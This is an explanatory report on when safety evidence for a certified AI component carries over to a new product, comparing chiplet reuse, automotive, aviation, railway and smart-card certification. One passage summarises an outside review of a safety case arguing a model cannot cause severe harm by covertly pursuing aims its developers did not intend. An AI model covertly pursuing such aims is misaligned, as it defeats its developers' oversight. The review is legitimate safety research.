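# Reusing a certified AI component across products: when safety evidence carries over and when testing must be repeated

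## What a safety certificate for an AI component covers

An AI component is a trained model, or a module built around one, that a supplier provides for use in other organisations' products. It might detect people in camera images, transcribe speech for a medical device, or draft replies for a customer-service system. The organisation that builds it into a product is the integrator. Where a failure could hurt someone, somebody has to gather evidence that the component is safe enough, and an outside body may examine that evidence and issue a certificate. This work is slow, so everyone involved would like to do it only once. Chip makers already do something similar with chiplets, small pieces of silicon that they qualify once and then build into many different packages. When a second customer wants to use a certified AI component in a different product, that customer needs to know which tests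 to repeat.

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A supplier makes a person-detection module that uses a neural network to locate people in camera images. An assessor has approved the module for use in driverless warehouse trucks. A company that builds robots to deliver meals and linen in hospitals wants to buy the same module, and the supplier offers the warehouse certificate with it.

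### The three parts of a safety claim

A certificate of this sort usually rests on a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI models, quotes the usual definition of a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". That last phrase limits the certificate more than any other part of the definition. A safety claim has to name a configuration, the safety requirement it meets and the context in which it meets it, because without all three the claim is too indefinite to test.

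The configuration is the exact version that was tested. For the detection module, that means the network's weights, the numerical precision at which it runs, the threshold above which it reports a person, and the software around the network. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report on aircraft systems, distinguishes the learnt model from the learnt component. The model is a mathematical formula that a learning algorithm has built from data, and the component also includes the routines that prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs. Good results for the model support a claim about the component but do not establish it, because a routine that squashes the image before the network receives it can make an excellent network perform badly. The report mainly covers static models, whose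 parameters stay fixed in service. A model that kept learning in use would soon differ from the certified version.

The requirement is what the component must achieve. In the warehouse, this means roughly that the module must report any person in the truck's path early enough for the truck to stop.

The context is everything around the component that can affect safety. Engineers often describe part of it as an operational design domain. For a learnt component, Agogino and colleagues define this as the description of the inputs its designers intended it to work on. The context also includes the braking system, whether anyone supervises the machine, and how badly a failure can injure somebody.

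Reuse in the strict sense keeps the configuration and changes the requirement, the context or both. The warehouse claim still holds for warehouses when the module is moved to a hospital. The hospital integrator needs a new claim, and it helps to know how much of the old evidence supports it.

A claim with parts left vague can look more portable than it is. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a team of six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers ran into trouble with all three parts:

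- **Configuration:** they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its guardrails, tools, long-term memory and scaffold, the software that splits up tasks and passes text to and from the model.
- **Requirement:** the safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident).
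- **Context:** "internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers called the document unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying such models. But an integrator who hoped to rely on it could not have listed how the new product differed from the original, because the document lacked the details of the original needed for the comparison.

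### Compatible, qualified and safe

"It works with our system" can mean that a component is compatible, that it is qualified, or that the product is safe. A component is compatible with a product if it connects and exchanges data with it. For example, the robot's computer can run the detection module, and the route planner can read the module's output. A component is qualified if it has passed a set of tests. Product safety is a property of the whole robot, which must not cause unacceptable harm.

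A module that is compatible with a robot might still miss every child in the building. A fully qualified module might be installed in a robot whose brakes are too weak to stop it even after a timely warning. Conversely, a mediocre detector may be good enough in a machine that moves very slowly and has a soft bumper. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the accuracy target for a learnt component as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of dealing with the errors elsewhere in the design. Whether a module is accurate enough therefore depends partly on the rest of the product. The supplier can measure the module's accuracy, but can't know whether it is sufficient for the hospital robot without knowing how the robot is designed.

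Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that a part meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its purpose. Even verification is less certain than usual for learnt components. The National Academies point out that the specification of such a component is in effect its data, and no one can collect data for every possible input. The detection module, for example, has a large set of labelled warehouse pictures where a switch would have a written rating.

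The US aviation regulator, the FAA, approves a part separately from its installation in an aircraft. Its web page *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* describes minimum performance standards for particular types of part, or "article". A manufacturer whose article meets one of these standards may receive authorisation to make it, "independent of the article's intended installation". Installing it requires another FAA approval, and the applicant must show that the article meets the airworthiness requirements of the particular aircraft model.

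### What the certificate certifies

A certificate can also cover an organisation rather than a component, as with ISO 9001, the best-known quality certificate in industry. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by the International Accreditation Forum and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), explains that the standard sets requirements for a firm's quality management system, not its products, and that certification does not imply a certified product.

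ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for certifying the management systems of organisations that develop, provide or use AI. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a single department can hold the certificate, and a new organisation may be able to obtain one before it is fully operational if its policies and procedures are in place. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which sets the rules for the auditors, also concerns the certification of management systems.

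A process certificate carries over to a second customer in the sense that the supplier runs the same processes for every customer. It gives the hospital integrator some reason to trust the supplier's test records and version control, but almost no information about whether the module can detect a person in a wheelchair.

Component certificates are closer to what the integrator wants, and electrical parts are a familiar example. UL, an American testing and certification company, puts a Recognized Component mark on parts such as power supplies, switches and motors. UL (2014) explained that these parts may be incomplete in construction or restricted in what they can do, because they go only into end products whose safety UL evaluates separately. Each part comes with "conditions of acceptability", which might specify the housing, wiring or temperature limits. Using a part outside those conditions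 triggers additional evaluation, and UL Solutions' *The UL Component Recognition Classification* warns that it can void the certification. Car makers have a near equivalent to these conditions, called assumptions of use. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the safety standard for industrial robots, similarly addresses the robot as an "incomplete machine".

A product certificate covers the finished product with the component inside it. The supplier in the example may well show the hospital company the warehouse truck's own approval, alongside the module's. The truck's approval is weaker evidence about the module than it looks. The truck may have passed because the module never missed anyone, or because a laser scanner stopped the truck whenever the module missed someone. Unless the hospital robot has the same scanner, the integrator needs to know which of these happened.

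### The case for testing once

Reuse can still be worthwhile, because repeating an assessment takes a lot of work even when nobody runs a new experiment. The outside review of the DeepMind safety case took about four person-months, and the argument it scrutinised had already been written. Collecting evidence from operation takes even more work. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a paper on autonomous vehicles, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) observe that records of failure-free operation are costly to collect, and that engineers often either reuse the whole record or discard it when the context changes. Hospital corridors probably resemble warehouse aisles in some respects that matter, and if so, discarding the warehouse record would be wasteful.

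Who should do the testing also depends on competence. The test programme that the National Academies outline for learnt components calls for a separate team with its own data, error rates for each scenario, deliberate attacks on the model, and checks that the model has not learnt to rely on some accident of its training pictures. A specialist supplier might do all of that, but a small robotics firm that buys the module because it lacks such specialists probably won't. A rule that made every integrator start from nothing could therefore replace one good test programme with a dozen poor ones. The supplier can't take over all the work, though, because it doesn't know the firm's hospitals as the firm does.

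The third argument is that using a module in many products reveals faults that one product would not. The National Academies hold that systems working in open surroundings need an "outer loop", in which engineers detect novel objects and situations, collect data on them and retrain the system. A supplier whose module runs in several kinds of machine will see more unusual cases, and see them sooner, than any one of its customers. This seems right, but every product that uses the module will also mishandle the same situations. Retraining the module to fix a fault creates a new configuration, so a fault found in a hospital leads to a changed module in a warehouse where the old one was certified and working.

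### The warehouse and the hospital

In the example the two settings differ as follows.

| | Warehouse truck | Hospital delivery robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighting | Even overhead light, few windows | Sunlit lobby, dim wards at night, reflections off polished floors |
| Clothing | Work clothes and high-visibility vests | Gowns, scrubs, blankets, street clothes |
| People | Trained adults, nearly all on foot | Patients, staff and visitors, including children and people in wheelchairs or on walking frames |
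| Speed and stopping | Fast and heavy, with a long stopping distance | Slow and light, with a short stopping distance |
| Where people appear | Mostly ahead, along an aisle | Often close by, from doorways and around corners |

ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023), the standard for driverless trucks, defines an authorised person as someone the truck's user has designated and trained on specific hazards, and a public zone as a space open to everyone without such training. It does not cover the additional hazards of trucks intended for public zones, for which it refers readers to the service-robot standard, or the additional hazards of operating under specific hygienic requirements. A hospital may well involve both. The draft revision of the service-robot standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), excludes driverless trucks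 that the truck standard covers and robots that count as medical devices. The hospital integrator therefore has to settle what kind of machine the robot is before asking what the old evidence is worth. ISO's page for the service-robot standard lists the revision as a final draft in its approval phase, due to replace the 2014 edition.

Even a difference in clothing can matter. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A detector trained in warehouses could similarly rely on reflective vests, and tests in warehouses where everyone wears a vest would not reveal the problem.

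Wheelchairs and children raise a different problem, because the training data may have included a few of them and the module may have handled those badly. Learning algorithms tend to keep the overall error rate low by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become common. The National Academies give the example of medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then used where the mix of patients is very different. Even an accurate measurement of the module's overall error rate in the warehouse could therefore be a poor guide to its error rate in the ward.

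The evidence is also likely to be uneven within the warehouse. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learnt components, divides the operating domain into situations, for instance by lighting or weather, to show which have good evidence. If the warehouse closes at night, the evidence for its certificate may include very few images taken in dim light, but the hospital robot will work in dim light half the time.

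The hospital robot's lower speed looks like the one difference that favours reusing the truck's module. According to a summary of the truck standard by ANSI, the American standards institute, a truck's brakes should be able to stop it within the operating range of its personnel detection. The robot is slower and lighter, so it needs less range. But it encounters people at close quarters, and its camera is mounted lower than the truck's. It has to recognise a pair of legs coming out of a doorway, or half a wheelchair, and tests of whether the module can find a whole standing adult far down an aisle do not cover that.

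Patients are also easier to hurt than warehouse workers. A bump that a worker would shrug off might knock over a frail patient. ISO's 2024 draft attaches a caution to two of the standards it draws on, including one on how fast parts of the body approach a machine. Anyone who uses their figures must consider whether those figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". False alarms can also do more harm in a hospital. A warehouse truck that stops for a person who isn't there loses a little time, but a hospital robot that does so in a narrow corridor may block a bed on its way to surgery.

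## What chiplet makers test once and what they test again

Chip makers face a problem like the hospital company's whenever they put an existing chiplet into a new package. The circuit stays the same, but the neighbouring components, power supply and cooling change, and often the workload does too. The industry has spent several years writing standards for this kind of reuse. The tests its engineers still run afterwards are a fair guide to how much work a good standard can save.

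A conventional processor is one piece of silicon, called a die. Production equipment cannot print a die above a certain size, and larger dies are more likely to contain defects. Chip makers therefore split big designs into several smaller dies and connect them inside one package. *UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Rea and Choudhary, 2025) gives die reuse as one reason for a common connection standard, because reuse shortens development time.

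"Testing once" can refer to a chip's design or to an individual die. Engineers check the design by simulation and on trial chips before production, and a finished design doesn't need these checks again. They also test each die that comes off the production line, because manufacturing leaves defects in some copies. Copies of an AI component don't vary in this way, because every customer for the detection module gets an identical file with the same faults. The comparison with AI is therefore closest after a die has passed its test, when the unchanged die is put into new surroundings.

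### What the UCIe standard guarantees

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for connecting chiplets. The consortium that maintains it formed in March 2022, has more than 140 member companies, and released version 3.0 in August 2025. The standard builds the connection in layers, and *Driving the Future of Automotive Compute with UCIe* (Chavali and Sousa, 2026) explains for car makers what each layer does.

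The physical layer carries electrical signals through metal contacts called bumps and the wires between them. At start-up it goes through link training, in which one die sends known patterns and the other adjusts its timing until it reads them reliably. At the two highest speeds, according to Rea and Choudhary, training also selects whichever of six preset signal shapes gives the receiver the widest margin. If a wire is defective, lane repair can move its traffic to a spare. Link training amounts to a small repeat test in every new package, because settings that worked in one package may not work in another.

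Above the physical layer sits the die-to-die adapter, which turns a slightly unreliable set of wires into a reliable channel. The sending die calculates a check value from each block of data and transmits it with the block. The receiving die repeats the calculation, and a mismatch triggers a retry. Rea and Choudhary give an error rate of one bit in 10¹² at 64 billion transfers per second, the top rate in version 3.0. That is about one wrong bit every 16 seconds on a single lane, or four every second across a cluster of 64 lanes. Yet the consortium's target for the link is far less than one failure in a billion hours, which is plausible only if the adapter catches nearly all of those errors.

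A designer may also run the link in raw mode, which bypasses the adapter, and must then handle errors elsewhere. A chiplet with an excellent record in a product that used the adapter could therefore perform much worse in one that doesn't, even though both products use UCIe and the silicon is the same.

The protocol layer defines what the bits mean. It can carry PCIe and CXL, which computers already use to connect processors with devices and memory, or stream other kinds of traffic. Later versions of UCIe add management functions for the whole package. One chiplet can act as a director and load firmware into the others over the sideband, a separate, slower channel. Urgent messages can interrupt routine ones on this channel, and Chavali and Sousa put the longest transfer time for an urgent message at about 60 nanoseconds.

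All of this helps data arrive intact and on time. UCIe does not cover what a chiplet computes, whether the answer is right, or what the product should do when the chiplet fails. Car makers follow ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for vehicle electronics, which grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A (least demanding) to D. In 2026 the UCIe Consortium's *Supporting the Future of Automotive Compute with an Open Chiplet Ecosystem* stated that UCIe defines neither ISO 26262 safety requirements nor ASIL targets. The consortium offers error detection, retry and lane repair as building blocks for a car designer's own safety strategy.

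Chiplets can be compatible in some ways and not in others. BTW Media, a trade publication, separates electrical, protocol, operational, functional and commercial compatibility, and judges that UCIe deals directly with the first two and increasingly with the third. Two chiplets with matching electrical links may still be unable to work together because one uses PCIe and the other CXL. The link also has different physical versions. The one for standard packages spans up to 25 millimetres, and the one for advanced packages spans up to 2 millimetres with much finer bumps. "Supports UCIe" is therefore about as vague as "AI model" was in the DeepMind safety case, and a buyer has to ask which version, package type, speeds and optional features are supported.

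### Testing from the bare die to the finished product

The reason for testing dies before assembly is mostly arithmetic. Chip makers call the fraction of working items the yield. Mota (2020), in *Production Test of System-in-Package with Die-to-Die PHY IP*, gives the yield of a package as a product:

package yield = (die yield)ᴺ × yield of the package parts × yield of assembly

Here N is the number of dies, and each die has the same yield. Suppose a package holds four dies, 90% of dies are good, and the package parts and assembly are perfect. One bad die ruins the package, along with any good dies in it, so the package yield is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At a die yield of 80%, which may be respectable for a large die made with the newest process, the package yield drops to about 41%.

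If a manufacturer has 100 dies at 90% yield and puts four in each package, it can assemble 25 packages without testing the dies first, and about 16 will work. If it tests them first, it can discard the ten bad dies and build 22 working packages from the remaining 90. At 80% yield, the figures are roughly 10 and 20. A die that has passed its tests before assembly is called a known good die, and the difference in working packages shows why the industry cares so much about having them. But the benefit depends heavily on how many faulty dies the test misses. If one in a hundred dies that pass is faulty, about 4% of four-die packages will contain a faulty die, as will about 11% of twelve-die packages.

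Multiplying the yields like this assumes that defects occur independently in each die. That is reasonable for defects caused by dust on silicon, but not for errors made by copies of a neural network. If the hospital robot ran one copy of the detection module on its front camera and another on its side camera, both would tend to miss the same patient under a blanket. An integrator who multiplied their miss rates would greatly underestimate the chance that both copies miss the patient.

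The die test also has gaps that its designers know about in advance and that extra work on the bare die cannot close. Some test circuits built into the die send a signal out through the transmitter and back into the receiver before it reaches the bumps, so faulty bumps can escape the test. The test can also miss faults in the last stages of sensitive output circuits and in functions that span two dies, such as a control loop with one half on each. Chavali and Sousa note that engineers cannot probe the finest bumps and have to reach the circuits through other contacts.

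Engineers test the connections between dies after assembly. IEEE 1838, a standard for test circuits in multi-die packages, allows the test circuits of several dies to join into one structure that a tester can reach through the first die. The tester can then check the bumps and wires between dies by sending signals from one die to the next and back. Where a link has thousands of very fine connections, designers may include spares to replace any that break during assembly. In 2024, imec, a Belgian microelectronics research centre, held sessions on another standard, then still in development, for testing and repairing connections between chiplets.

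These test circuits can fail when a block is reused. William Wang, chief executive of the design-software company ChipAgents, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Die Assemblies Require More Detailed Test Plan Earlier* that most failures in them today are integration failures, in which test or reset signals don't reach a reused block. Kiran Vittal of Synopsys added that even a small functional change to a design can affect its test circuits. A maker that slightly changes a chiplet for a second customer may therefore need to redo part of its test plan.

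Lastly, the manufacturer runs the finished package as a working system. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Integration and Testing* describes this system-level test as an essential production step between testing components and validating the end product, and adds that automotive use requires extra thermal and mechanical validation. For a chiplet going into a second package, the work divides roughly as follows.

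| Stage | What engineers look for | What carries over to a second package |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design verification | Mistakes in the chiplet's design | Most of it, if the design and its settings are unchanged |
| Die test | Manufacturing defects in each die | The test programme; every new die still has to pass it |
| Test after assembly | Broken bumps and wires, faults in functions that span dies | The built-in test circuits, but no results |
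| Package qualification | Failures from heat, mechanical stress and ageing | Knowledge of the die's weak points |
| System test | Wrong behaviour under real software and load | Very little |

### Heat, stress and neighbours

A known good die may still not work as expected in its package. John Ferguson of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that a die can work well on the test bench, but in the system it gets hot and comes under stress, and "it's not going to behave the same." The bench test therefore doesn't establish that the die will still meet its specification in the system. Ferguson gave no figures for how often a die falls short, and Siemens sells tools for this kind of problem, but the physical causes are well established and designers already allow for some of them.

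Heat is the most obvious. Chiplets from different vendors, perhaps made with different manufacturing processes, have different maximum temperatures, and a chiplet's transistors may not work properly above its maximum. UCIe 3.0 therefore includes a shared wire that any chiplet in a group can use to signal that it is too hot. The whole group then slows down to an agreed level, and if the temperature keeps rising, a second signal cuts the power. This protects the chiplets, but it makes the speed of one depend on the temperature of another. A processor that analysed every camera frame in time in one package might fall behind in another where it sits beside a hotter chiplet.

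The materials in a package expand by different amounts as they warm up, and the resulting mechanical stress can crack them or separate their layers. Stress can also change how a circuit behaves without breaking anything. In slides on the complexity of integrating car electronics, Aal (2025) gives the example of mechanical stress causing read disturbance in SRAM, the fast memory on a chip. In a read disturbance, reading a memory cell upsets the value in it. A test of the bare die would not reveal a problem that begins when the package squeezes the die.

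Some damage takes months or years to show. Devices that pass electrical tests at the factory can fail later under repeated heating and cooling, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring Reliability Becomes Harder In Multi-Die Assemblies*. Errol Akomer of Microtronic, an inspection company, uses the term "the walking wounded" for dies that are already compromised but still pass. A "known good" die has therefore only been shown to be good at the time of the test and under its conditions.

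One response is to test and reuse larger units. Ferguson said some companies work with known good stacks of dies and known good packages, which helps a little. But the heat of manufacturing can warp a finished assembly so that its contacts no longer line up with a test bench or the next part. Modelling the warp in advance might solve this, though Ferguson called it "an outstanding issue."

### Two cases from car electronics

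Cadence licenses ready-made circuit designs to chip makers, including a UCIe controller, the circuit that manages the link. In April 2025, the company blog article *Functional Safety in a Disaggregated World* (MBhatnagar, 2025) announced that the inspection firm SGS-TÜV had certified the controller to ASIL B. Customers can configure the controller in many ways, but the certificate is based on records of safety work that Cadence carried out on three configurations.

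SGS-TÜV looked at both random and systematic failures. Random failures happen when a sound circuit wears out or suffers outside interference. Engineers add mechanisms to detect them and calculate how many to expect in a billion hours of operation. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification or design, and a careful development process with records at every stage guards against them. A customer who uses one of the three configurations can enter Cadence's failure figures in the calculation for the complete chip, which MBhatnagar gives as a reason for certifying components. A customer who wants a fourth configuration can still draw some confidence from Cadence's development process, but somebody would have to redo at least part of the failure calculation because it depends on which circuits are present.

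Bhatnagar also writes that no single component can make a system comply with a safety standard. ISO 26262 allows a part to be developed as a Safety Element out of Context, before its maker knows which vehicle it will go into, but the car's designers still have to show that the whole system complies. An AI supplier would run into the problem of variants even sooner. The detection module has a numerical precision, a reporting threshold and an image size, and three options for each would give 27 configurations.

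The other case comes from Renesas (2026), a Japanese maker of car chips. It designs processors that run many applications side by side, for uses such as automated driving and the digital cockpit. The hardware uses an identifier, the RegionID, to control which application may use which resources, so that a fault in one application cannot disrupt another. Car engineers call this freedom from interference. Inside a single chip, RegionIDs are available wherever the hardware needs them, but conventional UCIe links cannot transmit them from one die to another.

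Renesas solved the problem by mapping the identifiers into the memory addresses that the link does carry. The company reports that the architecture supports ASIL D even when the processor consists of several chiplets. In its tests, the link still ran at 51.2 gigabytes per second, close to the speed of transfers within one chip.

Without that addition, the product would have lost a safety protection even if each die had worked as specified and the link had delivered every bit correctly. A third-party chiplet that followed only the UCIe standard presumably could not use Renesas's identifiers either. AI systems can also fail in combination when each part is safe alone. In the hospital robot, the detection module might attach a warning to each uncertain detection, while the route planner's input format had no place for the warning. The planner would then treat uncertain detections like certain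 ones, and testing the module and the planner separately would not expose the loss.

### Qualifying the parts, then the module

Chrysler, Ford and General Motors set up the Automotive Electronics Council in the 1990s to agree on common tests for electronic parts. Its best-known document, AEC-Q100, covers packaged integrated circuits. Renesas' *AEC-Q100 Qualification* describes it as a stress-test qualification based on failure mechanisms, meaning that each test is designed to cause a particular kind of failure. For the harshest grade, a comparison of test rules by Lilani, Yarbrough and colleagues lists a temperature-cycling test of 2,000 cycles between −55 and 150 °C, on 77 parts from each of three production lots. The manufacturer runs this test when it qualifies the part and does not repeat it for every later lot.

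A part that meets the Council's standards is suitable for the harsh environment of a car without further qualification tests of the part itself, so a second car maker can accept the results that satisfied the first. This reuse works because the Council fixed the test stresses in advance and made them severe enough to represent cars in general. The results hold as long as the new use stays within those limits and the part does not change. AEC-Q100 sets requirements for requalifying a part after a major change. Because the tests apply to a circuit in its package, the results cover the die and package together. Moving the die into a package with three other chiplets is surely a major change in the ordinary sense.

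The Council has a separate standard, AEC-Q104, for packages that contain several components. It covers multichip modules that manufacturers solder directly to a circuit board. According to everything RF, an electronics trade site, the procedure encourages module makers to use AEC-qualified parts and advises them to check those parts against the relevant standards before testing the complete module. Using qualified parts does not exempt the module from testing, because the module has reliability considerations of its own. For example, the joints between the parts did not exist when the part makers ran their tests.

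The same order of work would suit the hospital robot. The integrator could accept the supplier's tests of the module as a condition for starting its own, then test the robot with the module, camera, planner and brakes installed. Good parts make the robot more likely to pass and narrow down where to look if it fails. The analogy does not extend as well to the stresses used in testing, because the Council could choose a temperature range that covers nearly every car, while it is much harder to define a range of pictures that covers every building where a robot might meet people.

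### Chiplets from different makers in 2026

UCIe has been public since 2022, but testing whether products conform to it has taken longer to organise. *UCIe Test Enablement* (White, August 2024) outlined a compliance programme built around a "golden die", a reference chiplet against which to test other companies' designs. Someone had to validate the golden die first, and much was still unknown, including the test points, test conditions and parameter ranges. Version 2.0 of the standard appeared the same month. The consortium's announcement, as reprinted by TechPowerUp, described "an initial framework" for compliance tests of the physical layer, the adapter and the protocol.

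A compliance test also covers only the settings used in the test. Version 3.0 allows a designer to slow the link's clock to match, for example, a radio converter, so a link with a nominal rate of 16 billion transfers per second may run at anything from 12 to 16 billion. The consortium tests compliance only at the nominal rates, but Rea and Choudhary argue that the link will also work at the speeds in between because those speeds fall within the range for which the standard ensures interoperability. This is a reasonable inference for a clock, since a slower signal normally leaves more time to read each bit. But an AI supplier could not safely argue that a module which detects people in bright light and in near darkness must also detect them at dusk, because dusk brings long shadows and glare as well as a medium level of light.

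In the meantime, companies have tested their designs against one another's in pairs. Cadence and Intel began with simulations, when the lack of a common test platform made it hard to show that a design followed the standard. Intel and Alphawave Semi tested their designs together with one type of clock signal and excluded another, so their success applied only to the type they used. In early 2026 Intel and Cadence connected chiplets they had designed independently. The UCIe Consortium's *Chiplet Summit 2026* (2026) called this the industry's first live demonstration of interoperability over the standard-package version of the link. The link ran at 16 billion transfers per second, a quarter of the top rate in version 3.0. A demonstration like this is good evidence that two teams read the specification in the same way, but it doesn't show whether their chiplets would work with a third company's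 or last for years in a hot car.

Products are further behind. Wong (2026), in *Reflecting on the 2026 Chiplet Summit*, described the open chiplet market in February as "a work in progress". The version 3.0 chiplets shown there were in evaluation systems, and production was expected later in the year. Large AI processors already contain many chiplets, but apart from memory, these tend to come from a single company and use that company's own connections. AMD is planning its first Versal chips with UCIe links, which are intended to connect to various chiplets, including those from other vendors. It expects production chiplets in the fourth quarter of 2027, and they will use version 1.1, which dates from 2023. BTW Media searched the public record in 2026 and found no general list of certified UCIe products and no complete independent survey of packages in production that combine several vendors'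 chiplets. Such packages may exist unpublicised, but a buyer cannot yet choose interchangeable chiplets from a catalogue.

Most experience with reusing chiplets therefore comes from companies that control both sides of the connection and know how they tested each die. Even these companies test every new package. AMD says UCIe offers benefits such as the reuse of proven designs, faster time to market and possibly lower development costs, but it doesn't mention less testing. A chip maker that reuses a working circuit doesn't have to redesign it and can skip some of the tests of that circuit as a separate part. The company that assembles the package still has to test it, and a carmaker that uses the package still has to test the car.

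## How cars, aircraft, railways and smart cards reuse approved parts

A company that makes both of the components being connected can decide for itself how much to retest. When one company supplies a part, another builds the product and a regulator or outside assessor must approve it, they need written rules about what evidence each must provide. Cars, aircraft, railways and smart cards all have such rules, which let an integrator rely on a supplier's earlier work, often done for a different customer, but only within stated limits.

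### Cars: designing for assumed requirements

Under ISO 26262, development normally starts with the vehicle. Engineers list the hazards of a function such as automatic braking, set safety goals to deal with them, and derive requirements for the parts. The supplier of a Safety Element out of Context (SEooC) can't start with the vehicle, so it works from assumptions.

The supplier writes down the requirements and surroundings it expects the part to have and develops the part to suit them. It delivers the part with a safety manual that describes the built-in protective mechanisms and lists the assumptions of use. According to Microchip, a chip maker, the integrator must verify and fulfil all of these assumptions.

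Suppose a supplier assumed that a separate circuit would restart its microcontroller within 50 milliseconds if it froze. A car maker whose circuit takes 40 milliseconds can record that the assumption holds. If the circuit takes 200 milliseconds, the car maker has to carry out an impact analysis, which can end in three ways:

- The difference is harmless, perhaps because the function can safely stop for half a second, and the car maker documents why.
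- The car maker changes the car, for instance by fitting a faster circuit.
- The part is unsuitable, so the supplier modifies it or the car maker buys another.

Car makers also need to adjust the supplier's failure figures for their own products. Microchip distinguishes a part's failure rate from its residual rate, which accounts for the circuits the product uses and the share of failures its diagnostics catch. Two car makers can therefore start from the same figure in the safety manual and correctly arrive at different results.

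Suppliers word their claims with this in mind. Texas Instruments describes one of its components as an SEooC that "aids in achieving" systematic integrity up to ASIL B, but does not promise that a car containing it will reach that level. The car maker always has to do its own hazard analysis, set its own safety goals and validate the finished vehicle.

The procedure depends heavily on the list of assumptions, which is hard to compile well. In *A Harmonized Compositional Assurance Approach for Safety-Critical Systems*, a doctoral thesis on reuse in aircraft, cars and medical devices, Ruiz López calls identifying assumptions laborious and time-consuming. The thesis proposes "assurance contracts", which use semi-formal language to state what a component guarantees and what those guarantees depend on. This should make known assumptions easier to check, but the contracts can't cover conditions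 the supplier never noticed.

### Aircraft: credit for one objective at a time

The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-148, *Reusable Software Components* (2004), describes one acceptable way to reuse approved software such as operating systems, libraries and communication protocols. Companies may propose other ways. The FAA still lists the circular as active, although it refers throughout to DO-178B, a 1992 standard for airborne software that now has a successor. The FAA's *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* page lists the circular beside AC 20-115D, which is newer guidance on the DO-178 standards.

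DO-178B consists largely of objectives that developers must satisfy, such as testing the software against its requirements. The circular divides these objectives between supplier and integrator:

1. The supplier, the first customer and the FAA agree at the outset that the component is meant for reuse. For each objective, the supplier states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes, and what work remains for the integrator.
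2. The supplier delivers the requirements, design, code, test cases and results, a description of the interfaces, and a list of known problems. It also analyses how the component's behaviour could harm the system around it.
3. The first integrator completes the remaining objectives and gets its product approved. Only then does the FAA write an acceptance letter for the component.
4. A later integrator shows that the supplier's assumptions hold in the new system, completes the partial objectives again, and reviews the known problems and the component's record in service.

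An objective doesn't earn full credit if the integrator still has work to do on it, even if that work comes with exact instructions. If an assumption fails, for example because the integrator uses a different compiler, the integrator can't claim credit for the objective that depended on that assumption.

The later integrator can save a lot of work. If the component is unchanged and stays within the limits in its letter, and no new concerns arise, the FAA need not review the component's data again. But the circular lists many tasks that a supplier typically cannot complete, including testing the software with the other software and the hardware, measuring its timing and memory use, checking how it handles unexpected inputs, and any ground and flight tests. The letter must emphasise that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other.

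Once someone changes the component, the letter no longer applies. The companies must analyse the effects of the change and get the new version accepted as part of a project. The circular gives examples of changes that could affect safety, such as one that leaves less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time to spare.

The supplier must keep a list of everyone who buys or uses the component, and integrators must report in-service problems to the supplier and the FAA. An airworthiness directive, a legal order to correct an unsafe condition, may end the component's reusable status even if the directive concerns only one of the systems that contain the component. A supplier of AI models could keep such a list if it sold the detection module under contract, but not if it published the weights for anyone to download.

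### Railways: passing conditions down

EN 50129 is the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics. The current edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), was approved in April 2026. The 2018 edition remains available until its withdrawal on 31 May 2029, according to the British version, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026).

Railway engineers write safety cases at three levels. A generic product safety case covers a device, such as an axle counter, wherever it is installed. An axle counter counts wheels into and out of a stretch of track to check whether it is clear. A generic application safety case covers a class of installation, such as a standard design of level crossing that uses the axle counter. A specific application safety case covers a single installation, such as one particular level crossing.

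Safety-related application conditions connect the levels. The axle counter's supplier might set a maximum cable length and require a technician to check the sensor after any work on the track. The designer of the standard crossing can meet the first condition by specifying a short enough cable, but can't check sensors at crossings that don't exist yet. EN 50129 has long required the author of each safety case to show that every condition from the level below is either fulfilled or carried forward. The designer therefore includes the technician's check in the conditions for the crossing, and the railway that operates the crossing adds it to its maintenance rules. The 2026 edition contains a section on managing these conditions and a template for recording them.

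This arrangement supports cross-acceptance, in which one country's railway organisations accept an approval from another country. BSI aims cross-acceptance at generic products and generic applications, and excludes specific applications. CRR, the Irish rail regulator, makes the same division in its template for safety cases. A project may draw on generic safety cases, but only the application-specific safety case can support acceptance.

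The hospital robot would fit these three levels well. The detection module is the generic product, the robot model is the generic application, and the robot in a particular hospital is the specific application. The robot company might satisfy a condition on camera height for every robot it builds, but the hospital's managers need to know about a condition that corridors stay lit at night. The car procedure has no obvious place for such managers, because a car maker can't set conditions for every road.

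### Smart cards: test results that expire

A smart card, such as a bank card, combines a chip with software that often comes from another company. Laboratories evaluate the card's security under Common Criteria, an international standard, and a certification body reviews their work. One aim of evaluating the chip separately was to use a single evaluation for several applications and customers, according to *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024), a page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

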